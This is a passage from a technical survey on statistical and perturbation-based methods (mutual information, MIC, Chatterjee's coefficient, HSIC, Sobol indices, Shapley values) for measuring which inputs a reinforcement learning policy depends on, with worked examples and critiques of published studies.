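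The standard program searches only approximately because there are so many possible grids. *A Novel Algorithm for the Precise Calculation of the Maximal Information Coefficient* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2014) compared it with an exhaustive search on fruit-fly gene data and found a mean squared difference of 0.18, which is very large on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's own algorithm reduced this to below 0.001.

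MIC compares two single variables with ordered values, so it doesn't suit whole observations or unordered actions, but it can help prepare an explanation. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of MIC to group a model's dependent inputs, then assigns credit to the groups. Methods that credit inputs one by one can divide an important contribution among many near-duplicates, so that each gets little credit.

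### Chatterjee's coefficient

Chatterjee wanted a coefficient that is 1 exactly when one variable is a function of the other. To calculate it, the analyst sorts the rows by sensor reading, breaking ties at random, and checks how much the action jumps from each row to the next. If the action is a function of the sensor, neighbouring rows should mostly have similar actions. The formula is

ξ = 1 − n · Σ |rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ| / (2 · Σ lᵢ(n − lᵢ))

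where rᵢ is the number of rows whose action is at most the action in row i, and lᵢ is the number whose action is at least that large.

In a long record of the two-mode policy, the actions −3, −1, 1 and 3 have r = n/4, n/2, 3n/4 and n, respectively. Among rows with a reading of 3 or −3, the action switches between −3 and 3 half the time from one row to the next, so the average absolute change in r is 3n/8. Among rows with a reading of 1 or −1, it is n/8. The overall average is n/4, so the numerator is n³/4. The denominator is 5n³/16, which gives ξ = 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

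The coefficient's large-sample value is 0 only if the input and action are independent, and 1 only if the action is a function of the input. Unlike Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, it doesn't require the action to keep rising or falling as the input increases. In small samples its maximum is below 1. For example, it is 0.86 for 20 rows without ties.

The coefficient is asymmetric by design. If u = x² and x is uniform between −1 and 1, then ξ is 1 from x to u but only 0.25 from u to x, because u does not determine the sign of x. Chatterjee also found a large asymmetry in Francis Galton's measurements of 700 pairs of mother and daughter pea plants. The Pearson correlation was about 0.35 and ξ from mother to daughter was about 0.11, but ξ from daughter to mother was 0.92. Nearly every recorded daughter size occurred with only one mother size, which Chatterjee attributed to a quirk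 in how the data were collected or recorded. An analyst who finds a high ξ in a rollout should likewise check for rounding or other effects of logging.

The original coefficient takes one input variable, and later work extends it to several. Discrete inputs can instead be combined into one variable by numbering their combinations in any order. Numbering the eight combinations of sensor and mode from 1 to 8 gives a single input with ξ = 1.

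When the input and output are independent, ξ is approximately normal around 0, so a formula can give the significance threshold without shuffling. For 100 independent rows with the two-mode policy's action distribution, the 5% threshold is about 0.12. Rows from a rollout are not independent, so the analyst still needs a null distribution from swapped episodes or shifted series, as with mutual information.

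Speed remains a major advantage. Chatterjee timed each test of independence in seconds, using 200 shuffles for the other measures and the formula for ξ:

| Rows | Distance correlation | HSIC | MIC | Chatterjee's ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 5.0 | 17.5 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 861 | 1,097 | 0.011 |

Even if a rollout required 200 recalculations of ξ, 10,000 rows would take only a couple of seconds.

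Chatterjee also compared the tests' power, which is how often each one detects a dependence that exists. With 100 points, ξ did best on a W shape and a rapid wave, and worse than some others on a straight line, a circle and a relation in which x changes only the spread of y. On yeast gene activity data, ξ selected 215 genes that no other test did, most of them with clear oscillations. The weak result on the circle matters more for policies with modes, because Chatterjee generated the circle by giving each y value a random sign and a magnitude that depends on x, and the two-mode policy's action depends on its sensor in the same way.

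### Equal information, unequal values

The two-mode policy scores 0.28, 0.63 and 0.2 on measures that all run from 0 to 1. The scores differ because the measures define a perfect relation differently. Three other policies with the same sensor show this more clearly. One copies the reading, one squares it, and one keeps its sign but chooses a size of 1 or 3 at random. The HSIC column gives the scaled version of HSIC with the identity kernel.

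| Policy | Mutual information (bits) | Distance correlation | HSIC | MIC | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the reading | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squares the reading | 1 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps the sign, random size | 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Two-mode (keeps the size, random sign) | 1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.2 |

Each of the last three policies has exactly 1 bit of mutual information with its sensor, but their distance correlations range from 0.28 to 0.83. Distance correlation is higher for relations close to a straight line, so it ranks the policy that keeps the sign above the one that squares. Chatterjee's coefficient reverses that order because squaring makes the output a function of the sensor value, whereas keeping the sign with a random size does not. MIC is 1 for both because a coarse grid captures each relation perfectly. HSIC with the identity kernel does not use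 the order of the values and is the same for the last two policies.

Relabelling the actions also changes some of the values. If an analyst renumbers the two-mode policy's actions −3, 3, −1 and 1 as 1, 2, 3 and 4, distance correlation rises from 0.28 to 0.48, MIC from 0.63 to 1 and ξ from 0.2 to 0.6, while mutual information stays at 1 bit. Any numbering of unordered actions such as "jump" and "fire" is arbitrary, so mutual information or HSIC with an identity kernel is safer for them.

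A single cut-off such as 0.5 therefore makes no sense across measures. Manoharan and Kokkotas (2024) met this problem in *Finding Universal Relations using Statistical Data Analysis*, where they used Pearson correlation, distance correlation, mutual information and MIC to search for related properties of neutron stars. Their procedure needs a separate threshold for each measure, and they left the best choice partly open. An analyst comparing measures on a policy can convert each value to a p-value using the same null distribution, but p-values measure the evidence for dependence, not how strong the dependence is.

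### The dispute over equitability and power

Reshef and colleagues designed MIC to be equitable, meaning that it should give similar scores to equally noisy relations of different shapes. This would be useful for ranking hundreds of hidden units, because a unit with a wavy response would get about the same score as one with an equally noisy straight response. Critics disputed both the usefulness of the property and the claim that MIC has it.

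Simon and Tibshirani (2014), in *Comment on "Detecting Novel Associations In Large Data Sets"*, compared statistical power on eight kinds of relation as noise increased. MIC had less power than distance correlation on all of them except a high-frequency wave, and sometimes less than Pearson correlation. They recommended distance correlation for general use. *The Generalized Mean Information Coefficient* (2013) also found distance correlation more powerful for many relations, even than a modified MIC designed to have more power.

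Reshef and colleagues conceded the point about power in *Equitability Analysis of the Maximal Information Coefficient, with Comparisons* (2013), but argued that detecting a dependence and measuring its strength are different tasks. In their simulations, distance correlation scores depended strongly on the shape of the relation, much as Pearson correlation does. *Measuring dependence powerfully and equitably* (2015) added that Simon and Tibshirani had run MIC with default settings chosen for equitability rather than power. It also introduced a related statistic, TICe, which adds up the scores of many grids instead of taking the largest. TICe had about as much power as distance correlation, so someone who only wants to know whether an action depends on a sensor has little reason to use the original MIC.

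Kinney and Atwal questioned equitability itself. They turned Reshef and colleagues' informal description into a strict requirement that, if y = f(x) + noise, the score should depend only on R², the squared correlation between f(x) and y, and not on the shape of f. They then proved that no useful measure can meet this requirement. If y = x + noise, the same data also fit y = h(x) + other noise for any invertible function h, such as a cube, as long as the noise may depend on h(x). Both descriptions must get the same score because the data are the same, but their R² differs, so a score that depends only on R² must be constant.

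The proof relies on that permissive definition of noise. Murrell, Murrell and Murrell called the definition poorly constructed in *R2-equitability is satisfiable* (2014) and argued that a modified one can be met. Kinney and Atwal answered in *Reply to Murrell et al* (2014) that whether a measure is equitable depends strongly on which kinds of noise one allows. Reshef and colleagues objected in *Theoretical Foundations of Equitability and the Maximal Information Coefficient* (2014) that they had never claimed perfect equitability, only that MIC came closer to it than other measures in a variety of settings. The impossibility proof therefore rules out the strict property, but not an approximate version for a restricted set of relations.

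The evidence for the approximate version is also disputed. The original simulations used 250 to 1,000 points and estimated mutual information using Kraskov and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method with k = 6. Kinney and Atwal used 5,000 points and k = 1, and got the opposite result. Mutual information followed R² closely, whereas MIC depended on whether the function was monotone, especially when R² was below about 0.5.

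R² is a poor standard for policies with modes. In the two-mode policy, the average action is 0 at every sensor reading, so no function of the reading correlates with the action. A measure that depended only on R² would score this sensor the same as a sensor unrelated to the action.

Kinney and Atwal proposed a different requirement, self-equitability. If f(x) contains everything x reveals about y, then x and f(x) should get the same score for dependence with y. In the two-mode policy, |x| contains everything the sensor reading x reveals about the action. Replacing x with |x| leaves the mutual information at 1 bit and ξ at 0.2, but raises MIC from 0.63 to 1 and distance correlation from 0.28 to 0.53. Self-equitability seems a more useful requirement for analysing a network, since an engineer may feed it a raw reading or a processed one that carries the same relevant information.

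### HSIC as an explanation of image classifiers

In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) used HSIC to find which parts of an image affect a neural network's output. They divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and made hundreds of copies, blacking out each patch with probability 1/2. They ran the classifier on every copy and calculated HSIC between each patch's on/off variable and the output. A patch with a high value is important to the classification.

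The tests used 1,000 photographs and four classifiers. The deletion test removed patches in order of importance and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell, so a lower result is better. The insertion test added patches to a blank image in the same order, so a higher result is better. The results for one classifier, ResNet50, include two other methods based on random masks. One is RISE, an established method, and the other uses Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of the output.

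| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, smaller sample | 0.106 | 0.470 | 0.96 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.43 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.25 |

HSIC was much faster and did best on deletion, while RISE did best on insertion. Novello and colleagues suggest that deletion favours maps with sharply defined regions, like those from HSIC, and insertion favours spread-out maps, like those from RISE. If so, scores on the two tests depend on a map's style as well as its accuracy.

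Novello and colleagues also measured interactions, by calculating HSIC for two patches together and subtracting the values for each patch alone. This requires a special kernel, because with other kernels traces of the separate effects can remain. In a picture of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. They chose the pictures for this demonstration because the interactions in them were clear.

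The same subtraction detects the two-mode policy's dependence on its mode. With the corresponding kernel for its inputs and the identity kernel for its actions, HSIC is 1/16 for the sensor alone, 0 for the mode alone and 1/16 for their interaction. But the decomposition requires independent inputs. Novello and colleagues ensured this by drawing every mask at random, whereas the observations in a rollout are usually related to each other. Because the masks are random, a dependence also reflects the effect of changing the image, not just an association in recorded data. However, a photograph with half its patches blacked out may be unlike anything the classifier saw in training.

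## Measuring dependence by changing the inputs

A policy network is a function, so an analyst can run it on any input, including ones that never came up in a rollout. The analyst can change one input, hold the others fixed, and see how the output changes. This reveals the effect of the mode s in the two-mode policy, u = s · x, even though no measure detects that effect from recorded values of s and u alone. Methods of this kind differ mainly in what they substitute for the original value and how they add up the resulting changes.

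### Shuffling an input

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for models made of many decision trees, takes the substitute values from the record itself. The analyst shuffles one input's values among the rows, leaves the other inputs alone, and runs the policy on the altered rows:

importance of input j = average over rows of d(f(row), f(row with input j from another row))

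Here f is the policy and d measures the difference between two actions. For discrete actions, d is usually 1 if the actions differ and 0 otherwise. For continuous actions, d is often the squared difference.

In a long record of the two-mode policy, shuffling the sensor x changes its value in 3/4 of the rows, and shuffling the mode changes its value in 1/2. Every changed value changes the action, so if importance is the fraction of rows where the action changes, the sensor scores 0.75 and the mode 0.5. The sensor scores higher only because it has four possible values and the mode has two. If importance is measured by squared differences in the action instead, both inputs score 10, because shuffling the mode changes the action less often but by more.

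Shuffling also avoids the significance problem that slowly changing series cause for measures computed on recorded data. If the network ignores an input, such as the duplicate sensor whose weights are all zero, shuffling that input leaves every action unchanged, even if consecutive rows are similar. For a deterministic policy, any change in the actions proves that the network responds to the input, so the analyst doesn't need a null distribution.

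### Removing an input

The analyst can also disconnect an input by setting all its outgoing weights to zero. This is the counterpart of ablating a hidden unit, and it has the same effect as feeding the network a 0 for that input at every step.

But 0 is not a neutral value. The two hidden units of the two-mode policy together compute

u = |x + 3s| − 3

which equals s · x in all eight cases but not elsewhere. With the sensor removed, the action is always 0. With the mode removed, it is |x| − 3, which is 0 or −2. The policy never takes either of these actions on its real inputs. The average squared change is 5 for the sensor and 7 for the mode, whereas a network that computed s · x for every possible input would score 5 for both. Two networks that behave identically in every real state can thus get different results when an input is removed.

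### A policy for treating sepsis

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied both methods to a policy that treats simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulation condenses about 17,000 patient records into 716 typical conditions. The policy receives 47 numbers describing the patient's condition, including age and blood pressure, and picks one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure.

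The simulation is small enough for Gross to calculate the probability of survival exactly instead of estimating it from sample runs. Under the trained policy, the probability was 0.8751, the highest that any policy can reach; the lowest is 0.633. Gross then removed individual inputs and recalculated the probability. It fell most without the input that records how much fluid the patient received in the previous four hours. Permutation importance also ranked this input first in 93.4% of the states.

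Gross concludes that the policy relies almost entirely on past doses and hardly responds to the patient's condition. In the simulation, past doses and the patient's condition are closely related, so this doesn't reduce survival, but the policy could fail where the relationship is weaker.

The results support ranking this input first, but they don't support "almost entirely", because one input out of 47 can rank first even if the other 46 together matter more. The substitute values are also a concern. The network trained on only 716 different observations, so almost every shuffled row describes a patient unlike any in training. If the network receives doses in raw units, removing the input is equivalent to falsely reporting that the patient has had no fluid, rather than withholding the amount.

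Gross also used different outcomes for the two tests, scoring removal by survival over the whole treatment and shuffling by the action in a single state. An input could often change the action without affecting survival, because some states have several equally good treatments.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide the variance of the output among the inputs. Each input has a first-order index S and a total index T:

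S_j = Var(E[u | x_j]) / Var(u)

T_j = 1 − Var(E[u | all inputs except x_j]) / Var(u)

E[u | x_j] is the average action at a given value of input j. The first-order index is the share of the action's variance that the best-fitting function of input j alone can explain. It is never lower than the squared Pearson correlation and can be much higher. For example, if u = x² and x is distributed symmetrically around zero, the index is 1 even though the correlation is 0. The total index is the share of the variance that remains unexplained when every other input is known, so it includes input j's interactions with the other inputs.

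The two-mode policy's action averages 0 at every sensor reading and in each mode, so both first-order indices are 0. Both total indices are 1, so all the variance comes from the interaction between the sensor and the mode. The sensor and the action share 1 bit of mutual information, but the first-order index doesn't detect this dependence because the sensor changes the spread of the action and not its average.

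Choosing a different output can give the sensor a nonzero first-order index. The index is 1 for the size of the action, |u|, and 1/3 for an on/off variable that marks whether the action is 3. The mode's first-order index stays at 0 for any function of the action, because the mode and the action are independent.

The total index is closely related to shuffling. If the inputs are independent,

T_j = (average squared change from shuffling input j) / (2 · Var(u))

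For the two-mode policy, this gives a total index of 10 / (2 · 5) = 1 for each input. The analyst needs one extra run of the network per row for each input.

*Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence* (Guan, Amoudruz and colleagues, 2026) uses Sobol indices to explain a policy that helps simulate turbulent flow. Weather and climate models use grids too coarse to represent small eddies, so they need a formula for the effect of the missing ones. The policy repeatedly adjusts a coefficient in such a formula. Its input is a spectrum, a list of how much swirling motion the flow contains at each scale, from the largest eddies to the smallest that fit on the grid.

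In all four flows that Guan and colleagues analysed, the indices were highest for the largest eddies, followed by those close to the grid's limit. Eddies of intermediate size had little influence. This makes physical sense because the large scales contained between 92.3% and 94.5% of the flow's kinetic energy, and the eddies near the limit exchange energy directly with those too small for the grid to resolve.

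A Sobol index depends on how much an input varies as well as on how sensitive the policy is to it. If u = x₁ + 10 · x₂ and x₁ varies ten times as widely as x₂, both inputs have an index of 0.5, even though the action is ten times as sensitive to x₂. Guan and colleagues describe the policy as more sensitive to the large scales, but the high indices for large eddies may partly reflect larger fluctuations at those scales.

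### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. To explain a policy, the analyst treats the inputs as the members and the output in one particular state as the earnings. With n inputs, the value for input j is

φ_j = Σ [|C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C and j) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every set C of inputs that doesn't contain j, where |C| is the number of inputs in C and v(C) is the expected output when only those inputs are known. If we reveal the inputs one at a time, the first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in C come before j. So φ_j is the average change in the expected output when j is revealed, taken over all these orders.

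Suppose the sensor reads 3 in mode 1, so the action is 3. Revealing either input first leaves the expected action at 0, and revealing the other then raises it to 3. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 1.5. In general, each input gets half of the action, u/2. These values average 0 over the record, which is why analysts usually average their absolute values instead. That gives 1 for both inputs.

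The same averaging solves the problem with the chain rule for mutual information, which gave the mode 1 bit or 0 bits depending on the order. With mutual information as v, the Shapley values are 1.5 bits for the sensor and 0.5 bits for the mode.

An exact calculation needs v for every subset of the inputs. There are 65,536 subsets for 16 inputs and about 140 trillion for the 47 inputs of the sepsis policy, so analysts often use approximations.

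### Simple models that imitate a policy

Shapley values explain one state at a time. SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025, uses them to build a simple model of the whole policy. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, describe the procedure:

1. Calculate the Shapley values of all inputs in each recorded state.
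2. Sort the states into clusters with similar Shapley values, one cluster per action.
3. Find states about equally far from the centres of two clusters, and treat them as the boundary between two actions.
4. Fit a linear regression to these boundary states.

The original method was designed for tasks with two actions. Qian and Zhao extended it to the video games Ms. Pac-Man, with 9 actions, and RoadRunner, with 18. They used a network to reduce each screen to 16 features, labelled each boundary state with the action the original policy would take there, and fitted decision trees as well as regressions. With one boundary state for each pair of actions, they had only 36 states for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for RoadRunner.

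A model's score in the game was a poor guide to how well it matched the policy. One decision tree for RoadRunner outscored the original policy but chose the same action in only 54.7% of states. A logistic regression for Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action as its policy in 82.9% of states but scored poorly. Matching the policy's actions matters more than the score for finding out which inputs the policy uses, because a tree that chooses a different action in almost half of the states is largely a different policy.

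*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) dropped the boundary states and fitted the simple models to every recorded state. These models again included decision trees, a common choice. Saulières lists 34 works that imitate a policy with a simpler model, and 17 of them use trees. In RoadRunner, the trees earned 98.9% and 102.7% of the returns of the policies they imitated, which were trained with DQN and PPO. ReShap still calculates Shapley values, but only to describe each input's influence, so a tree that imitates the policy well is not evidence that the Shapley values are right.

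ReShap's results for a simulated moon lander are easier to interpret because the eight inputs are physical quantities such as height and angle. Vertical velocity had the most influence on the policies from all three training algorithms that Qian and colleagues tested. They also fitted a logistic regression, which calculates a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and picks the action with the largest sum. The regression achieved 99.1% of the PPO policy's return, compared with 81.8% for the decision tree, so a rule built from linear scores can land almost as well as the network.

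An ordinary linear regression that predicted the action's number crashed the lander. This isn't evidence of non-linear dependence, because the actions are numbered arbitrarily.

### Related inputs and impossible observations

The inputs in a rollout are usually related, and shuffling one of them alone breaks that relation. Many pendulum tasks, for example, give the policy the cosine and sine of the angle as separate inputs. Shuffling only the cosine can produce a row in which both are 1, which is impossible for any angle. The network was not trained on such rows, so its response to them may be irrelevant to its real behaviour. Here, shuffling the cosine and sine together solves the problem.

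Sobol indices also fail to divide the variance into separate shares when the inputs are related. If two sensors always agree and the action is their sum, each has a first-order index of 1, so the shares add up to 200%. Both total indices are 0, because knowing one sensor's reading already determines the other's. The spectrum in the turbulence study may have a milder form of this problem, since motion at one scale drives motion at others.

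The two-mode policy shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that in a record the mode is 1 whenever the sensor reading is positive and −1 whenever it is negative, so every action equals |x|. The formula gives the mode a total index of 0 on this record, because the sensor reading already determines the mode. If an analyst instead draws the reading and the mode independently and queries the network, the total index is 1, but half of those queries combine a reading and a mode that never occur together in the record.

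One response is conditional sampling, which fills in the unknown inputs with values that actually occur alongside the known ones. Qian and colleagues define v in this way to avoid unrealistic states. For a policy π that gives action a a probability in each state,

v(C) = Σ P(state | known inputs in C) · π(a | state)

where the sum covers the states that the policy visits. The equivalent for shuffling is to exchange values only between rows whose other inputs are similar.

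Conditional sampling keeps the queries realistic, but it can give credit to inputs that the network ignores. Take the two-mode policy with the ignored duplicate sensor, in a state where both sensors read 3 and the mode is 1. The Shapley values of the action are:

| Input | Unknown inputs drawn independently | Unknown inputs drawn conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Ignored duplicate | 0 | 0.5 |
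| Mode | 1.5 | 2 |

The first column shows how the network uses its inputs. In the second column, the duplicate scores as high as the sensor because it carries as much information about the action. An engineer deciding which sensor is safe to unplug needs the first column.

Conditional sampling is also harder to do. With continuous inputs, hardly any two rows match exactly, so the analyst has to estimate the conditional distribution from limited data. Querying the network was supposed to avoid this kind of estimation problem.

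An analyst can also discard altered observations that are too far from any in the record. When the mode always follows the sign of the sensor, this would discard every row with a changed mode, and the analyst would learn that the mode can't be tested realistically with this record. Conditional Shapley values for the same record would be 0 for the mode, which an analyst could easily mistake for proof that the network doesn't use it.

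### One step or a whole episode

Altering an input can change a single action or the whole course of events. Tedrake's pendulum controller, on which the two-mode policy is based, shows both effects when the pendulum has too little energy. If the analyst reverses the mode for one step, the torque briefly acts against the swing, which shows that the action depends on the mode, but the controller makes up the lost energy in the steps that follow. If the analyst reverses the mode at every step, the pendulum keeps losing energy until it hangs still, which shows that success also depends on the mode.

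Changing an input throughout an episode also changes the states that the policy visits. Some later actions will differ only because the policy is in a different state, so a difference between two whole episodes mixes the policy's response to the input with the environment's response to the policy. To isolate the policy's response, the analyst has to keep the recorded observations and change them one row at a time.

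### Random pushes to a pendulum

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied whole episodes by changing a policy's actions instead of its inputs. They trained two policies, A and B, to swing up a pendulum with a weak motor. Each episode lasted 200 steps. In the first 75, they added a small random push to the torque that the policy had chosen, and they took the total reward over the rest of the episode as the outcome. At each step the reward was

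−(angle)² − 0.1 · (angular velocity)² − 0.001 · (torque)²

with the angle measured from upright. For each policy, they generated 100,000 different sequences of pushes and ran 100 episodes with each. They made the pushes as large as they could without seriously harming performance.

They then condensed these data into a small causal model with one cause, Z, and one outcome, the later reward Y:

Y = α · Z + noise

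One function calculates Z from all the states and actions in an episode, and a second calculates how far a sequence of pushes should shift Z. Training adjusts both functions and the constant α until the small model responds to pushes nearly the same way as the real episodes. In the linear version, Z is a weighted sum with one weight for each variable at each time step. The non-linear version replaces each weight with a curve built from 128 overlapping bell shapes and adds up the curves.

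For policy A, only the non-linear version showed that the agent did better when swinging the pendulum clockwise from the lower right than counterclockwise from the lower left. The task is symmetric and the starting angles were evenly spread, so the difference must come from the policy. A conference presentation of the work, *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), gives average rewards of −28.01 for starts on the right and −30.38 for starts on the left, each with a standard error of 0.04. The difference is modest, at about 8%, but too large to be sampling noise.

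For policy B, both versions showed that more negative torque would improve the result, so a straight line was enough. The policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then drove it through a full turn to get it upright again.

Kekić and colleagues also point out that the linear version can't represent U-shaped relations. They don't single one out for the pendulum, but the reward contains one, since it falls as the pendulum leans away from upright in either direction. For policy A, the linear version gave the angle mostly negative weights late in the episode, which they interpret as a penalty for leaning. But a negative weight means leaning one way lowers the reward and leaning the other way raises it, so the linear version did not really capture the penalty.

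The non-linear version also misses some kinds of dependence. It adds up a separate curve for each variable, so the contribution of one variable can't depend on the value of another. If x and s are balanced and independent, no sum of a curve in x and a curve in s explains any of the variance in s · x, so this model could also miss a reversal like that of the two-mode policy.

Flexible curves can also fit patterns that aren't there. Kekić and colleagues proved that, for a certain class of systems, a small model that matches the real one exactly is unique apart from its scale and starting point. They suspect this guarantee fails when the pushes cover only part of the possible range. To limit the problem, they penalise models in which the distribution of Z is far from normal. In tests on artificial systems with known answers, the penalty helped most when the pushes were small compared with the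 random noise.

They also applied the method to a simulated robot arm that returns table tennis balls. The linear version showed that the moments around the hit mattered most, but not which positions were good or bad at those moments. The non-linear version showed that swinging forward too early lowered the reward, and that balls were harder to return if they travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced near the net. The positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with this result about which balls were harder to return.

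All these results relate states and actions to the return, but they don't show how the actions depend on the inputs. They show that policy B should apply more negative torque when the pendulum is near the top, but not which of its observations leads it to apply too little. An analyst could find out by adding the random pushes to the observations and recording the actions, keeping the pushes small enough that the observations stay realistic.

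## Mutual information measured in trained agents

Researchers have measured mutual information in agents that move robot arms, play video games, drive cars and stream video. The values often depend heavily on the bins, the sample size and the states the agent visited, so they are hard to interpret as properties of the network. Few of these studies include a correlation or a linear model for the same data, so it is usually unclear how much of the dependence is linear.

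### A robot arm learning to reach

Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025), in *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the mutual information between states and actions shows how well an agent has learned. They trained a simulated robot arm to move its hand to a random target, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. They divided each of the three state dimensions into 10 bins, giving 1,000 possible states, and each of the three action dimensions into 7 levels, giving 343 possible actions. They counted how often each combination occurred over 200,000 training steps.

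| Quantity, in bits | First value | Last value |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the state | 3.39 | 4.44 |
| Entropy of the action | 8.37 | 6.68 |
| Information between state and action | 0.84 | 2.83 |
| Information between the state–action pair and the next state | 3.15 | 1.93 |

The average episode shortened from about 450 steps to about 4, so the agent learned the task. Reid and colleagues conclude that successful learning makes actions depend more strongly on states, even as the agent encounters a wider variety of states.

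The increase from 0.84 to 2.83 bits is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The first value comes from only 5,000 steps, and counting overestimates mutual information in small samples. The bias formula for independent variables needs the number of bins in use. When some values are much more common than others, 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number, here about 10 states and 330 actions. The formula then gives

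(10.4 − 1)(330 − 1) / (2 · 5,000 · ln 2) ≈ 0.45 bits

so roughly half of the first value could be bias. For the last value, which uses all 200,000 steps, the same calculation gives less than 0.01 bits. The true increase may therefore be larger than the reported one, from about 0.4 bits to 2.8.

A second difficulty is that every value covers all the steps since training began, so the last one describes a mixture of all the policies the arm ever had rather than the final policy alone. Performance levelled off after about 75,000 steps, but the mutual information kept rising, from about 2.5 to 2.83 bits. This could be only because early, nearly random behaviour made up a shrinking part of the record. Mixing policies can also create dependence through a shared drift, as in the false alarms that Papadopoulos and Psannis found. Freezing the policy at several stages and recording the same number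 of steps from each copy would avoid both problems.

The information between the state–action pair and the next state peaked at 3.46 bits before falling to 1.93. Reid and colleagues interpret this as broad exploration followed by specialisation, but bias could explain much of the fall. The effective number of state–action pairs in the first window is about 1,900, for which the formula gives a bias of 2.6 bits. This figure is very rough because there are so few rows per combination, but the bias must have been large at the start and had almost disappeared by the end. The paper also puts the peak at about 20,000 steps in one passage and 80,000 in another.

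Some of the paper's other figures are also inconsistent. Its introduction gives a rise in mutual information from 29.8% to 37.3% of the state entropy, but its table gives 25% and 64%. A later passage describes the 64% as the share of the agent's choice of action that the state reveals, but that share is the mutual information divided by the action entropy, which is 42%. The definition of the state is also unclear. The methods section describes it as the distance from hand to target, but the results section describes it as the hand's position, which alone would not be enough to determine which way the arm should move.

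Reid and colleagues trained four agents and say the patterns were the same in all of them, but they report only one agent in detail. They did not calculate a correlation. In a reaching task, a good action should be roughly proportional to the remaining distance in each direction, so a linear regression might have captured most of the dependence.

### Faulty sensors and faulty motors

Reid and colleagues also tested whether mutual information can locate a fault. They froze the trained policy, ran it for 20,000 steps and added random noise from step 10,000 onwards, either to the observations, like a faulty sensor, or to the actions, like a worn motor. They calculated each quantity over a sliding window of 2,000 steps. With a noise variance of 0.1, the changes in bits were:

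| Information between | Noise in the actions | Noise in the observations |
|---|---|---|
| State and action | +0.003 | −0.058 |
| Action and next state | −0.177 | −0.668 |
| State–action pair and next state | −0.119 | −0.589 |
| State and next state | −0.80 | −1.83 |

They conclude that the pattern shows whether a fault is in the motors or the sensors, because a motor fault makes the results of actions less predictable but leaves the link between state and action intact, while a sensor fault damages both.

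The table only weakly supports the abstract's claim that sensor noise causes pronounced drops in the link between state and action. The drop is only 0.058 bits, which windows of 2,000 steps can't measure reliably. Before the noise, the agent used about 27 states and 150 actions. That makes 4,050 possible combinations for 2,000 steps, and the bias formula gives a bias of about 1.4 bits. In both tests the number of actions in use fell to about 61, which would lower the bias to between 0.5 and 0.8 bits. The actual shift was probably smaller, because the entropy of the actions fell much less than their number, so the lost actions must have been rare. Even a shift of a tenth of a bit would hide the reported changes.

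Without a clear difference in the first row, the two faults differ mainly in how far the other values fall, which also depends on the strength of the noise. When Reid and colleagues raised the variance of the action noise to 1.0, the information between state and next state fell by 1.32 bits instead of 0.80. A severe motor fault could therefore look like a mild sensor fault. Repeated runs at several noise levels would show how much the two patterns overlap.

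### One rule with many values

Four training runs are too few to show how much mutual information varies. Papadopoulos and Psannis did 100 training runs on a game in which agents repeatedly decide whether to cooperate, and measured the mutual information between an agent's observation and its action. The learned policies had more than 0.6 bits in 66 runs, less than 0.3 bits in 16, and between 0.3 and 0.6 bits in the other 18. The first five runs had suggested that the values fell into two cleanly separated groups.

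The comparison also included an agent with a fixed rule, a version of tit-for-tat that responds to the majority of the others. Its mutual information averaged 0.880 bits but ranged from 0.004 to 1.000, solely because the other agents' behaviour varied. For a deterministic rule, the mutual information equals the entropy of the action, so it is close to 0 whenever the others nearly always do the same thing. At 0.004 bits, the agent departs from its usual action in about one round out of 3,000.

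A third type of agent, which evolved instead of learning, cooperated in 0.3% of rounds. Its actions had an average entropy of 0.03 bits, and their mutual information with any observation can't exceed that.

Repetitive behaviour can also inflate an estimate of mutual information. *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025) measured the mutual information between robot agents' internal features and the true state of the task. In a ball-bouncing task, a basic PPO agent that had learned to trap the ball and repeat the same motion had the highest value, which the paper calls artificially inflated. With discrete states, repetitive motion lowers the maximum possible mutual information, so the inflation probably comes from the estimation. Repetitive motion confines the data to a few dimensions, where estimators tend to miss less of the dependence. In a Baoding-ball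 task, the values followed performance more closely, and an agent with additional self-supervised training had nearly three times the mutual information of the basic agent.

### Which inputs steer a video stream

*SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) uses mutual information to rank the inputs of agents that control mobile networks. One of these agents chooses the quality of a video stream based on measurements such as the network's bandwidth and the recent download speed. *SIA* turns each measurement into a symbol that records whether it is rising or falling, how high it is, and, if there is a forecast, where it is heading. Each measurement has at most 45 possible symbols, few enough to estimate the mutual information by counting.

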